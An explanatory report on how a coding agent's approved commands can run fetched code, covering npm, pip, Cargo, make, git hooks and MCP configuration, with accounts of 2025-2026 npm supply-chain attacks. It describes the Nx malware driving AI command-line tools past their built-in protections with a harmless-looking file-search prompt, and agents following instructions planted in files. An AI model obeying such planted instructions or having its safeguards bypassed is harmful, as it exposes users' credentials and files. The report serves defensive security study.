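# Approving an AI agent's tool call when fetched code decides what the call does

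## What is approved and what then runs

An AI agent is a language model that acts by proposing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is one concrete request, such as a shell command with its arguments. On a software developer's machine, much of what a coding agent proposes is routine work the developer would have done anyway, such as listing a directory, running the tests or installing a package. Some commands can do damage, so the products built around these models can ask for permission before running them. The permission covers the command, but what happens after the command starts often depends on other people's code, which the approver has normally not read.

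Package managers ran strangers' scripts long before agents existed, but agents make the problem worse, mostly by running many more commands. Monperrus (2026) points out in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that an agent may run dozens of shell commands in one task without anyone reviewing each one.

### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, checks, runs and records the tool calls that the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This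 repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, describes four steps: the model proposes a tool call, the harness checks it, a human approves it, and the tool executes. The harness checks the call against stored rules, which allow some commands outright and forbid others. If no rule settles whether the call may run, an approver decides. If the approver allows it, the tool runs and its output returns to the model.

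Either a person or another model can approve an agent's tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks a person before most file edits, shell commands and network access when it runs in what Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls Manual mode. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start by default in "auto mode", where a second model reviews the actions. OpenAI's Codex can also use a separate reviewer agent in place of a person. One reason for the shift is that people approve nearly every request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This suggests that prompts seldom stop anything, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most proposed commands are presumably fine.

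### One install, followed through

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a sales chart to a web page. The agent reads the project, finds no charting library in it, and proposes `npm install example-charts`. The package name is invented for this example. npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, downloads published code and any other packages that code requires.

The approver now has one line to judge. Anthropic's documentation shows a Manual mode prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), a note that the command requires approval, and a choice of answers. For the chart, the description might read "Install charting library", but this text also comes from the agent. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) summarises the work of the security researcher Weng, who observes that a coding agent writes the explanation shown in its own approval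 dialog.

The user says yes. npm downloads `example-charts`, the packages it needs, and the packages those need in turn. One of them, three levels down, has a lifecycle script, which is a command in a package's metadata that the package manager runs at a set moment. npm runs this one right after installation. The script is fetched code, meaning code from a package, repository or server that neither the user nor the agent wrote and that the approver has normally not read. Nobody in the conversation mentioned the package it came from, but the script runs with the user's credentials and file permissions, just as the user's own programs do.

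| | What the prompt showed | What the script could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One package name | Its own instructions, plus any further code it downloads |
| Files | Nothing | Everything the user may read or change, inside the project and outside it |
| Secrets | Nothing | Keys, tokens and passwords in files or settings open to the user's programs |
| Network | Nothing | Any server the machine can contact |
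| Other programs | Nothing | Anything the user could start, including programs that outlive the install |

This example makes two assumptions. The first is that the user has a version of npm older than 12, or a project that allows this script. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' lifecycle scripts unless someone has explicitly allowed them. The second is that no sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach, blocks the install. OpenAI runs Codex's commands in a sandbox by default, with the network off and access typically limited to the current workspace. But a fresh install normally needs the network, so the agent would have to ask for more access than the default, and the user would again see a one-line request.

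Lifecycle scripts are only one kind of expansion point, a place where a tool, while carrying out one command, runs further code specified in a project, dependency or configuration file.

### Permission for a call and permission for an effect

An effect is something the running code does to the world, such as reading a secret, changing a file, opening a connection or starting a process. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects into six classes to count them. Four are processes, files, network access and changes to the environment, which means the settings a session or machine passes to its programs. The other two are containers, which are packaged and partly isolated systems, and uses of MCP, the Model Context Protocol, through which agents call tools on outside servers. The classes are coarse. A "file" label doesn't show which file changed, and a script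 that only reads a secret from its environment gets no environment label, although that may be exactly what a user would worry about. Wu and colleagues' approval system does record reading a credential file as a consequence in itself.

Call-level authorization grants or denies permission based on the tool's name and arguments. Claude Code's stored rules work this way. If a user answers "yes, and don't ask again" to `npm test`, the harness saves a pattern, and any later command that fits it runs without a prompt, even in new sessions. The harness enforces these rules, so the model cannot override them. But the rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule to block a program or prompt before running it is not a security boundary around that program. It recommends sandboxing for limits that do not depend on how a command is worded.

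Effect-level authorization means deciding or enforcing permission based on what the execution does. For the chart, such a permission might allow writing inside the project folder and contacting the package registry, but not reading the user's keys.

The difference between what is approved and what runs matters because a command's text does not determine its effects. Wang writes the effects as *E*(*c*, *σ*), where *c* is the call and *σ* is the state of the machine when the call runs, including the project's configuration and any scripts installed in it. Call-level authorization depends on *c* alone. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, in two workspaces. The command is meant to clear out old build products and build again, but `make` takes its instructions from a file called a Makefile, and the two workspaces have different Makefiles.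 In one workspace the command deletes a folder of build products that `make` can regenerate, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's saved history. An approver who reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Whose power the script uses

The install script can do so much because it has ambient authority, meaning that its permissions come from the user who runs it rather than being granted for the task. A setup script may need only to write a few files in its own folder, but it gets access to everything the user's account can reach. Agents start with the same access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude can run any command its user could run from the terminal.

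Ambient authority sets up the confused deputy problem, named after the title of a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. A deputy is a program that holds power on its owner's behalf, and it becomes confused when someone without that power gets it to use the power for them. The author of the package three levels down cannot read the user's files, but npm can because it runs under the user's account. As designed, npm takes the author's script from the package's metadata and runs it with the user's rights. This in effect gives the author those rights without a stolen password.

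The agent is also a deputy, since it acts with the user's rights, and it chooses what to install based partly on web pages and project files that strangers wrote. Hardy's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", refers to the classic alternative. A capability is a specific, transferable grant of power over a specific resource, which a program receives instead of full access to the account.

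### Three different failures

People who say that an approval "failed" may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ.

*The agent proposes a bad call.* It might misremember the name of the charting library and ask to install a lookalike. Wu and colleagues list the usual causes: the agent makes a mistake, goes beyond what the user wanted, or follows instructions planted in a file or a tool's output. The bad call appears in the approval prompt, so an attentive approver has some chance of catching it.

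*The call that runs differs from the one approved.* This can happen even when the approver's judgment is perfect. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes how a loosely recorded approval can be used twice, with different arguments, or after the approved file's name has come to point to another file. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* collects security companies' reports of approval prompts that showed a path inside the project while a symbolic link (a file that points to another) sent the write elsewhere. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) quotes Weng's standard for preventing this, "what you approve is what executes".

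*The approved call runs as written, but nobody showed the approver its effects.* The chart install fully meets Weng's standard, because the user approved `npm install example-charts` and exactly that command ran. The rest of this report is about this failure, in which every name is correct but the effects are missing.

Zhang and colleagues define this gap exactly. Let Rep(*b*) be the set of effects that the approval record *b* states, and Eff(*τ*) the set of effects in the actual run *τ*. The record has a gap whenever Eff(*τ*) ⊄ Rep(*b*), meaning that the run had at least one effect the record does not state. A record can state effects that did not happen and still pass, as long as it includes all those that did. For the chart install, Rep(*b*) contains only "process", because the user agreed to start a program. Eff(*τ*) contains at least "process", "file" and "network".

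Zhang and colleagues call the gap between what is approved and what runs "approval laundering", but Wang uses the same phrase for a wider family of failures. In some of them, an approval is applied to a call it should not cover, such as one from a different agent or a later session. In others, the approval does cover the call, but the call has effects that the approval did not name. In one of Wang's experiments on this second kind, a user approves one exact `git commit` command, which saves a snapshot of chosen changes. Wang had planted a hook in the project, a small script that git runs before each commit, and this hook adds every changed file to the snapshot. The agent later runs the approved command unchanged. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the user had never meant to include (the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 66%, so the rate is imprecise). Wang also built a token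 that ties an approval to recorded details such as the agent, the session and the arguments. The token stopped approvals given to one agent from being used by another, but it made no significant difference in the hook experiment because every recorded detail was correct.

### The gap without an attacker

The `git commit` experiment involved no attack, and Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between what was approved and what ran in real projects. In one test, an agent asked to install the dependencies of a fixed version of Vite, a JavaScript build tool. The approval record identified the command exactly but listed only one effect, starting a process. The package manager then ran the project's own post-install script, and the install wrote files into the workspace. This run made no recorded network connection, although package installs commonly do. In another project, the agent called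 a named documentation tool through MCP. The record included the use of the tool but not the accompanying connection to a remote server.

Zhang and colleagues treat the innocent and hostile cases as the same gap. They differ only in who controls the code or configuration that adds the effect. An attacker who gets a script into a dependency uses the same path as a maintainer whose script sets up the project.

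The ordinary Vite install had an effect that was missing from the prompt, so an approver cannot treat every such effect as a sign of trouble. Blocking them all would stop a great deal of normal work. The approver has to know what the effects are and which of them the task calls for.

There is evidence that knowing a command's effects before deciding whether to allow it helps. Wu and colleagues first run each command in a sandbox they can roll back, then give a model a report of what the command did before the model decides. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command invoked, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. But the method requires tracing every command and taking a snapshot before each one. Zhang and colleagues instead predict effects from the project's files before anything runs. Their policy asked for an additional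 decision in 9 of 17 workflows where the run then had no class of effect beyond those the command alone had disclosed. Can permission be given for effects instead of calls, and how much delay, how many extra prompts and how much blocked work would that cause?

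## How an ordinary command comes to run someone else's code

When a routine developer command runs extra code, that code usually enters through a file that the tool reads after the command has started. Zhang and colleagues scanned nine public repositories for such files and found 81 entries that could make a routine command run more code. They picked the repositories in advance, so the count doesn't show how common such entries are, but all 81 use documented features of widely used tools.

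An expansion point can be described by the command someone types, the file that selects the extra code, who controls that file, and when the code runs.

### Scripts in JavaScript packages

Every npm package has a `package.json`, written by its publisher, that gives the package's name, version and dependencies and may also contain scripts. According to npm's *scripts*, an install runs the `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts in that order. npm passes each script to the operating system's shell as a line of text, so it need not be JavaScript and can start any program on the machine.

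Which scripts run also depends on the exact form of the command. `npm install` with no package named also runs the `prepare` script of the user's own project, while `npm install example-charts` does not.

A package can also start a build without declaring any script. If its main folder contains a file named `binding.gyp`, and the package defines no `install` or `preinstall` script of its own, npm runs `node-gyp rebuild`. node-gyp compiles C or C++ code into a module that Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, can load. The publisher controls `binding.gyp`, which can name commands to run. A reviewer who searches every `package.json` for scripts will miss this build. *npm install runs code you never read* (Reehals, 2026) warns that npm's `--ignore-scripts` option does not stop it, but npm's manual indicates that the option suppresses the whole step in which the build happens. GitHub's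 *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm 12's default block on dependencies' scripts also covers this build.

Dependencies that come from a Git repository instead of npm's public registry can run code earlier. If such a package has a `prepare` script, npm installs the package's development tools, runs the script, and then packs and installs the result. Before npm 12, a settings file inside a Git dependency could by default also change which program npm used as Git. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, this allowed code to run during an install even with `--ignore-scripts`.

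### One install, from version numbers to first use

When the user approves `npm install example-charts`, npm starts by resolving versions. It asks the registry for the current release, say 2.4.1, and reads that release's list of dependencies. The list usually gives version ranges, such as `^1.3.0`, which accepts any later release below 2.0.0. npm normally takes the newest release that fits, then repeats the process for each dependency's own dependencies. Reehals notes that a handful of requested packages can turn into hundreds.

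All of this happens after the approval. The user approved a name, and the code fetched under that name depends on what hundreds of publishers have released by the time the command runs.

A lock file removes this uncertainty for later installs. npm's lock file, `package-lock.json`, records the exact version of every package and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. But `example-charts` is new to the project, so the lock file has no entry for it until npm adds one during this install. After that, anyone who runs `npm ci` gets exactly the packages the lock file records.

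Next, npm downloads each package as a compressed archive and checks it against a hash. For a package already in the lock file, this check catches any change since npm recorded the hash. For a new package, the hash comes from the same registry as the package, so a match shows that the download is intact but not that the code is safe. The package's own files are now fixed, and npm unpacks them into the `node_modules` folder. Unpacking a package from the registry runs none of its code.

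Next, npm runs the install scripts. `example-charts` has none, but the package three levels down has a `postinstall` script. npm starts that script in the package's own folder and passes it the location of the folder where the user typed the command, so the script can find the user's project without searching.

This script may need a program compiled for the user's type of computer. Including a version for every type would make the package very large, so the script downloads the right one. Mintlify's hosted copy of the documentation for Bun, another JavaScript package manager, gives an example. The example script checks the operating system and processor, uses them to build a web address, downloads the file there and marks it as executable.

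The lock file's hash covers the package that contains the script, but not the file that the script downloads in this second stage. The server can change that file over time, or send different files to different users, without any version number in the project changing. A publisher can prevent this by writing the expected hash into the script and having the script reject any file that doesn't match. The Bun example has no such check, and a lock file doesn't show which publishers include one.

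When the last script exits without an error, npm reports success and the agent writes the page's chart code, which imports `example-charts`. The package's main code does not run until a program first imports it, perhaps in a test a minute later or in a visitor's browser the following week.

### Python and Rust builds

pip, the usual installer for Python packages, often runs no package code during an install. Many packages come as wheels, which are archives that their publishers have already built and that pip only has to unpack. If there is no suitable wheel, pip can download a source distribution and build it on the user's machine. Smith and Kluyver (2015), in *PEP 517*, the Python standard for such builds, describe how a request for one package can lead pip to find, download, build and install a second one that exists only as source. The command is `pip install foo` either way. Whether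 it runs a build depends on which files the publishers uploaded and which computer the user has.

A file named `pyproject.toml` inside the source distribution selects the build code. One entry lists the packages that the build needs, and another, `build-backend`, names a Python object. pip imports this object and calls its functions. pip's *Build System Interface* gives the order:

1. pip creates a temporary environment.
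2. It installs the build dependencies there.
3. It calls the backend to obtain the package's metadata, if it needs to.
4. It calls the backend to build a wheel.

The metadata includes the package's own dependencies, so pip may have to run a package's build code before it knows everything it will install. pip's documentation calls the temporary environment "isolated", meaning that it stops the build from using or replacing the user's own copies of libraries. The build code can still read the user's files and use the network.

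The build dependencies are also fetched code, and because pip puts them in a temporary folder, they don't appear among the user's installed packages afterwards. They may also change from one build to the next. A backend can add dependencies during the build, and an example in pip's documentation points to the main branch of a Git repository, whose contents change with every commit.

Many older packages have a `setup.py` script and no backend entry, so pip uses a backend that runs the script. setuptools' *Build System Support* acknowledges that these scripts allow arbitrary execution. Under PEP 517, many projects can share one well-known backend instead of each writing a script, so there is less unfamiliar code to trust. But a project can also include its own backend in its source folder, which scikit-build-core's *Wrapping the build backend* calls the "escape hatch" for build steps that need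 arbitrary Python. A `pyproject.toml` that looks like a short list of settings can therefore still let its publisher run arbitrary code, as `setup.py` did.

Building a Rust project can run code from its dependencies. Cargo, Rust's package manager and build tool, compiles dependencies from source. Cargo's *Build Scripts* explains that if a package has a `build.rs` file in its main folder, Cargo compiles and runs that file just before building the package. The publisher can name a different file in the package's `Cargo.toml`, or turn the feature off. Any command that builds the package can run the script, including `cargo test` and `cargo run`.

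Cargo normally hides a build script's output, so an agent reading the terminal doesn't see it. Cargo reruns the script whenever any file in the package changes, unless the script sets narrower conditions, so an edit to an unrelated file in the agent's own project can trigger it. Cargo's documentation says scripts should write files only to one output folder, but nothing enforces this. Rust's *Explore sandboxed build scripts*, a 2024 project goal, acknowledges that build scripts can do anything, "from network requests to executing arbitrary binaries", and that this is "by design".

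### Commands that follow the project's own instructions

The Makefile that `make` follows defines targets, each with shell commands to run and possibly other targets to complete first, so `make test` may run the commands of several targets. Without a named target, `make` normally starts with the first one in the file. A Makefile can also run shell commands while `make` is still reading it, before any target starts. Anyone whose changes reach the project controls these commands, including the agent, which may have edited the Makefile a few steps before asking to run `make`.

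`docker build` follows a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for assembling the files and programs of a container. A `FROM` instruction names an existing image to start with, and `RUN` instructions execute commands inside it. An image name such as `node:22` can refer to a newer image next month, so an unchanged Dockerfile can produce different results. `RUN` instructions often install packages, in which case `docker build` can run other people's code at every point where npm or pip can. These commands run inside a container, though, and can normally read only the files that the build passes to them. They can usually reach the network but not the user's keys.

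Test commands also run code other than the tests themselves. `npm test` runs up to three scripts from the project's `package.json`: `pretest`, `test` and `posttest`. For these scripts, npm adds the programs of installed packages to the shell's search path, so a `test` script containing only `jest` starts a program from a dependency. Python's `unittest` finds test files by name and imports each one to find its tests, which runs the file's top-level code before the first test begins. Test files usually import the project's own code, which imports its dependencies, so a test run is often the first time an installed package's main code runs.

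### Git hooks

Wang's `git commit` experiment relied on one hook, but Git has many, and its manual lists the action that triggers each one. A commit can trigger `pre-commit` at the start, two hooks that handle the commit message, and `post-commit` at the end. Other hooks run after `git checkout` has updated the files, after `git pull` has merged changes, or before `git push` sends anything. Git looks for the hook scripts in the project's `.git/hooks` folder, unless the `core.hooksPath` setting names another folder.

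Cloning a Git repository does not copy its hooks. Schindelin (2008), a Git developer, explained on the project's mailing list that it would be "rude, and also insecure" to install, without the user's agreement, something that may call other programs. By contrast, until 2026 npm ran dependencies' scripts without asking the user.

Git does not let a repository add hooks by itself, but another tool can add them afterwards. In the Vite install that Zhang and colleagues traced, the post-install script ran `simple-git-hooks`, which sets up Git hooks. Such an install, once approved, can change what every later `git commit` does, although the approval prompt for the commit looks the same. If a setup script points `core.hooksPath` to a folder inside the repository, the hooks can also change with each `git pull`.

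Git settings can start programs too. A proposal that Bjarmason replied to on a mailing list in 2022 listed several such settings. One, `core.fsmonitor`, can name a program that Git runs before it scans the project folder for changes. `git status` performs this scan, so even a command that seems only to read files can run other code. Like hooks, these settings are meant to stay local, and cloning a repository does not copy them.

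### Editors and tool servers

Sometimes code runs without any command for an approver to read. An editor task is a stored command, such as one that builds the project or starts a local server. The editor Visual Studio Code keeps these tasks in the project's `.vscode` folder, so anyone who can change the project can change them. A user can start a task by name, but some tasks start automatically. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes configuration files for editors and coding agents that run commands when someone opens a folder or starts an agent session, usually after a single prompt asking whether to trust the project.

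JetBrains' *Project security* says that the company's Rust editor may run build scripts and procedural macros when it opens a trusted project. A procedural macro is code that the compiler runs to generate other code. In *Build Security*, a 2026 discussion on the Rust developers' forum, one participant wrote that users know running untrusted code is dangerous, but that it's surprising that just viewing code can be dangerous too.

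MCP configuration determines where calls to an agent's named tools go. A project file such as `.mcp.json` can map a server's name to either a program on the user's machine or a web address. The same call can therefore reach a local program in one project and a stranger's server in another. Zhang and colleagues traced a call to a documentation tool and found that the file setting its destination was only 123 bytes long.

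The harness may start a local server well before the agent calls any of the server's tools. In tests for Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex started a server defined in a project's settings as soon as the trusted project opened. A remote server's code never reaches the user's machine. The operator can change that code between two calls, and the change wouldn't show in the tool's name or the project's files.

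### Install time, import time and production

Approving an install covers, at most, the code that runs during that install. The package's main code runs later, under a different command, and often with less scrutiny. If the user once answered "don't ask again" to `npm test`, a test run may import a newly installed package for the first time without a prompt. In production, the package runs on a server without involving the agent's approver, and it can reach customer data and the server's credentials instead of the developer's keys.

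Developers disagree about how much the distinction matters for security. In *Build Security*, one participant argued that restricting Rust's build scripts alone isn't worth the added complexity, because a dependency's ordinary code runs a few seconds later anyway, when the developer tests the program. Some packages can run code at start-up without the program calling it. Another participant pointed out that build scripts and macros can insert code into the finished program. Build-time restrictions wouldn't affect that code, because it runs only when the program does.

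Socket, which sells software supply-chain security tools, reports that almost every worm and credential stealer in the npm registry since late 2025 ran during installation, before any application code loaded. Install scripts are useful to attackers because they run on every machine that installs the package and allows scripts, even if no program imports the package. If fewer machines allow install scripts, attackers can move their code into the part of the package that runs on import. That code would reach fewer machines, but it would still run with the user's permissions unless something else limited it.

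### Why the features exist

Many packages include C or C++ code that must be compiled for a particular processor and operating system. According to npm's documentation, compiling on the target machine is the only valid use of `install` and `preinstall` scripts, and authors should almost never need to write either. Many authors write `postinstall` scripts for other jobs, such as downloading a ready-made program, generating source files or preparing a test database. `prepare` scripts translate TypeScript into JavaScript or produce compressed copies of the code. Publishers normally run them before uploading a package, so that users don't need the build tools.

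Rust's build scripts do similar work. They look for a C library on the machine, compile a bundled copy, or generate Rust code from a specification. Rust's *Explore sandboxed build scripts* warns that "half of the ecosystem would collapse" if Rust removed them without an alternative, because some foundational packages use them to connect to C libraries. Tight restrictions could also break legitimate scripts. One participant in *Build Security* called sandboxing `build.rs` hopeless, since scripts for system libraries need to search the system and build or link arbitrary code.

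Publishers can avoid some of this by compiling their packages in advance for each type of computer, as Python's wheels allow. Users then don't have to run a build, but the compiled code they receive is much harder to read than the source. Publishers also have to prepare a version for every system people use, and users without a matching version still have to build from source.

These are the expansion points for the commands described here. The npm entries apply only if the npm version or the project allows the scripts to run.

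| Command or action | File that selects the code | Who controls it | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm install`, declared scripts | Each package's `package.json` | The package's publisher | During the install, after unpacking |
| `npm install`, implicit native build | `binding.gyp` in the package | The package's publisher | During the install, if the package has no `install` or `preinstall` script |
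| `npm install`, Git dependency | `package.json` in the dependency's repository | That repository's maintainers | Before npm packs and installs the dependency |
| `pip install`, source distribution | `pyproject.toml` or `setup.py` | The publishers of the package and its build tools | While pip obtains metadata and builds the wheel |
| `cargo build`, `cargo test`, `cargo run` | `build.rs`, or a file named in `Cargo.toml` | The package's publisher | Just before Cargo builds that package |
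| `make` | Makefile | The project's contributors | While `make` reads the file and completes targets |
| `docker build` | Dockerfile | The project's contributors and the base image's publisher | During the build, inside a container |
| `git commit`, `git checkout`, `git pull`, `git push` | Scripts in `.git/hooks` or the `core.hooksPath` folder | The user, and any program that can write there | Before, during or after the Git action |
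| Running an editor task or opening a folder | Files in `.vscode` and similar folders | The project's contributors | When someone starts the task, or when a trusted folder opens |
| `npm test`, Python's `unittest` | `package.json`, or files with matching names | The project's contributors; dependencies' publishers control the code these import | Before and during the tests |
| A named MCP tool call | `.mcp.json` or the agent's settings | The user or the project's contributors; the operator controls a remote server's code | Local server: often when the project opens. Remote server: at each call |
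| Starting a program that uses the package | The program's import statements | The project's contributors choose the package; its publisher writes the code | At first import, in development, testing or production |

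## Attacks that ran through routine installs

Since August 2025, attackers have repeatedly hidden credential-stealing code in well-known npm packages, and ordinary installs have run it. They usually got in with a maintainer's stolen login or token, a string that lets a program log in to a service as the token's owner. Several maintainers and victims have published timelines that show what triggered the theft and whether anyone had a chance to refuse.

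### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about 4 million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). The maintainers' advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces in *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, traces the break-in to an automated job on GitHub that checked the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The job copied each title into a shell command, so a command written into a title would run. The team added this job on 21 August and removed it from the main branch a day later, but older branches still had it. The team believes that on 24 August an attacker used one of those branches to start the project's publishing job with altered instructions, which sent the team's npm token to the attacker.

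Two days later the attacker published malicious versions of `nx` and several companion packages. Each had a `postinstall` script, so any install that included one ran the attacker's code. Some victims had no Nx project but used the Nx Console extension for Visual Studio Code. When they opened the editor, the extension installed the newest `nx` just to check its version number, and that install ran the script.

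The script collected keys, tokens and passwords and posted them to a new repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It worked only on macOS and Linux. It quit immediately on Windows, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*.

The malware also tried to use AI coding tools already on the machine, so in this attack the install started the agent rather than the agent starting the install. JFrog reports that it tried Gemini, Claude and Amazon Q, using an option that bypassed their built-in protections. The prompt instructed the model to act as a file-search agent, find text and configuration files, and write a list of their locations, but not their contents, to a file. The request would have looked fairly harmless to anyone who judged it alone. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for such a search.

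npm removed the malicious `nx` releases a little over four hours after the first one appeared, though two companion packages stayed up until the next morning. BeyondMachines cites a count by the security company Wiz of more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files in the leaked data. The damage continued after the removal. Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* dates a second wave to 28 August, when attackers used stolen tokens to make private repositories public.

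Neither publishing nor installing the package went through an effective approval. Nx's maintainers needed a second factor, such as a code from a phone, to log in to npm, but anyone holding the token could publish without one. Developers who typed `npm install` had in effect approved the install themselves, while those whose editor extension installed the package had not approved anything.

### The Shai-Hulud worms, September and November 2025

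The Nx attacker had to break into each project separately. Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads copies of itself) that security researchers disclosed in September 2025, automated that step. The CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) says the attack probably began with a campaign to harvest credentials. A `postinstall` script in an infected package ran TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding secrets left in code by mistake, and collected what the tool found.

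If the worm found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in to the registry as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions of them. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages. Each stolen publishing token can start another round of infected releases, so a worm like this has no single period of exposure.

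A second version appeared on 24 November 2025 and used a `preinstall` script. Accounts from two companies show how ordinary the triggers were.

At the software company Trigger.dev, an engineer trying out a new project ran a command that started `pnpm install` (pnpm is an alternative to npm). A malicious script in one of the packages launched a background process, hid its output and returned immediately, so the install finished with no warning. The attacker then had the engineer's GitHub access for 17 hours and made 669 copies of repositories. In the last ten minutes, the attacker overwrote 199 branches and closed 42 pull requests. The company never identified the package, partly because the engineer may have deleted the project.

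Some safeguards did work at Trigger.dev. GitHub rejected four attempts to overwrite branches that the company had protected. The worm also couldn't infect the company's own packages, because the engineer's machine had no npm publishing token and publishing required a second factor.

Postman, which makes tools for developers, was less fortunate. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* describes an automated build of a project that lacked a proper lock file. The build installed infected versions of the project's dependencies, and it had access to a token that could publish Postman's own packages. Within about fifteen minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Nobody had to approve the install or the releases. Chehab says the infected packages were available for about six hours, but according to the times in the same account, almost eleven hours passed between the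 build and the removal of the last infected versions.

Estimates of the second worm's reach depend on what people count. Trigger.dev puts it at more than 500 packages and 25,000 repositories. Datadog Security Labs looked for people whose data had leaked and found at least 500 GitHub users, belonging to more than 150 organisations.

### axios, March 2026

axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. Its lead maintainer lost control of his npm account through an elaborate deception, which he described in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) quotes in *Re*. Someone posing as a company's founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message told him that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was a remote access trojan, a program that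 gives an attacker control of a computer.

The attacker used the maintainer's npm credentials to publish two new versions of axios, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. The attacker changed the package by adding a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`, whose name resembles that of the established package `crypto-js`. The attacker had published a first version of this dependency on npm about 18 hours earlier.

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommends checking developers' machines and build servers for `npm install` and `npm update` commands. The dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, downloaded further programs during the install, including another remote access trojan. According to United Nations University, anyone who later inspected the installed package would have found clean metadata and no install script. Even a careful review of the installed files could therefore have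 missed the attack.

The first version went online at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and npm removed both malicious versions at 03:15. Users noticed the problem at around 01:00 and reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. Another axios contributor then alerted the community and contacted npm.

Datadog Security Labs counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on axios. At the usual rate, npm would deliver about 1.8 million copies of axios in three hours. The number of infected machines could be far lower, because that figure includes every version and projects with a lock file would normally have stayed on an older one.

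An approver could have checked the spelling of `npm install axios` and the package's reputation and long history without finding anything wrong. CISA's advice afterwards included watching for unexpected programs and network connections during `npm install` and `npm update`, which means checking the command's effects as well as its name.

### Miasma and its relatives, May to August 2026

The 2026 successors to Shai-Hulud spread through installs too, but some also planted code that didn't need an install to run.

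The first large wave of these attacks ran only through installs. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that an outside researcher discovered them after 20 minutes. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attackers abused the project's automated builds and took a publishing token from the memory of a running build. The releases therefore came from the project's trusted identity, and the attackers did not need a maintainer's password. The malicious versions still caused harm despite their quick discovery. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) confirms an intrusion into the company's GitHub environment, but not into its customers' production systems.

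The Miasma attack became public on 1 June. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the attackers apparently used a compromised GitHub account to insert code into packages for one of the company's web interfaces. Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026) reports at least 32 malicious releases, in packages that together had about 80,000 downloads a week. A `preinstall` script stole credentials and tried to spread to any other packages the victim could publish.

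Two days later, another wave hit 57 packages. Hive Security reports that this one ran through `binding.gyp`, so checking `package.json` for suspicious scripts would not have revealed it.

The worm also spread through the configuration files of editors and coding agents. In *Your agents answer to Hades*, Fogel (2026) describes a variant that needs only one stolen GitHub token. The variant adds files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Visual Studio Code to every repository the token's owner can change. When another developer opens a copy of one of these repositories in any of these tools, the files start the credential stealer with that developer's full permissions.

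Fogel found that several of these launchers run without a prompt, while SafeDep describes tools that usually ask once whether to trust a project. Both can be true for a developer who trusted the repository months ago and has now fetched the latest changes, because the earlier approval may cover the new files.

In early June, GitHub disabled access to 73 Microsoft repositories across four of the company's GitHub organisations, according to The Hacker News (2026). 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* cites researchers who found that the planted malware would steal credentials when people opened it in AI coding tools. Outside researchers also linked the incident to the Miasma attack. The repository count doesn't show how many developers opened one. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*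 says Microsoft notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded content from the repositories.

WorkOS reports that in an attack on 4 August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of JavaScript packages, and published releases with a malicious `preinstall` script. To every branch it could reach, the worm also added launchers that ran the malware when someone opened the repository in Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. Cloning the repository did not trigger them, but opening the clone did, even for a developer who only wanted to read the source.

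These launchers run before the model proposes any tool call, so call-level authorization has nothing to check. Hive Security warns that removing the malicious package doesn't stop the launchers, because they remain in the project's own files.

### Roo Code's list of safe commands

Roo Code is a coding agent that works inside a developer's editor. Its publicly catalogued vulnerability, CVE-2025-58374, was a poor default rather than an attack. According to OSV's *Roo Code* (2025), users could turn on automatic approval for a list of commands, and in versions up to 3.25.23 the default list included `npm install`.

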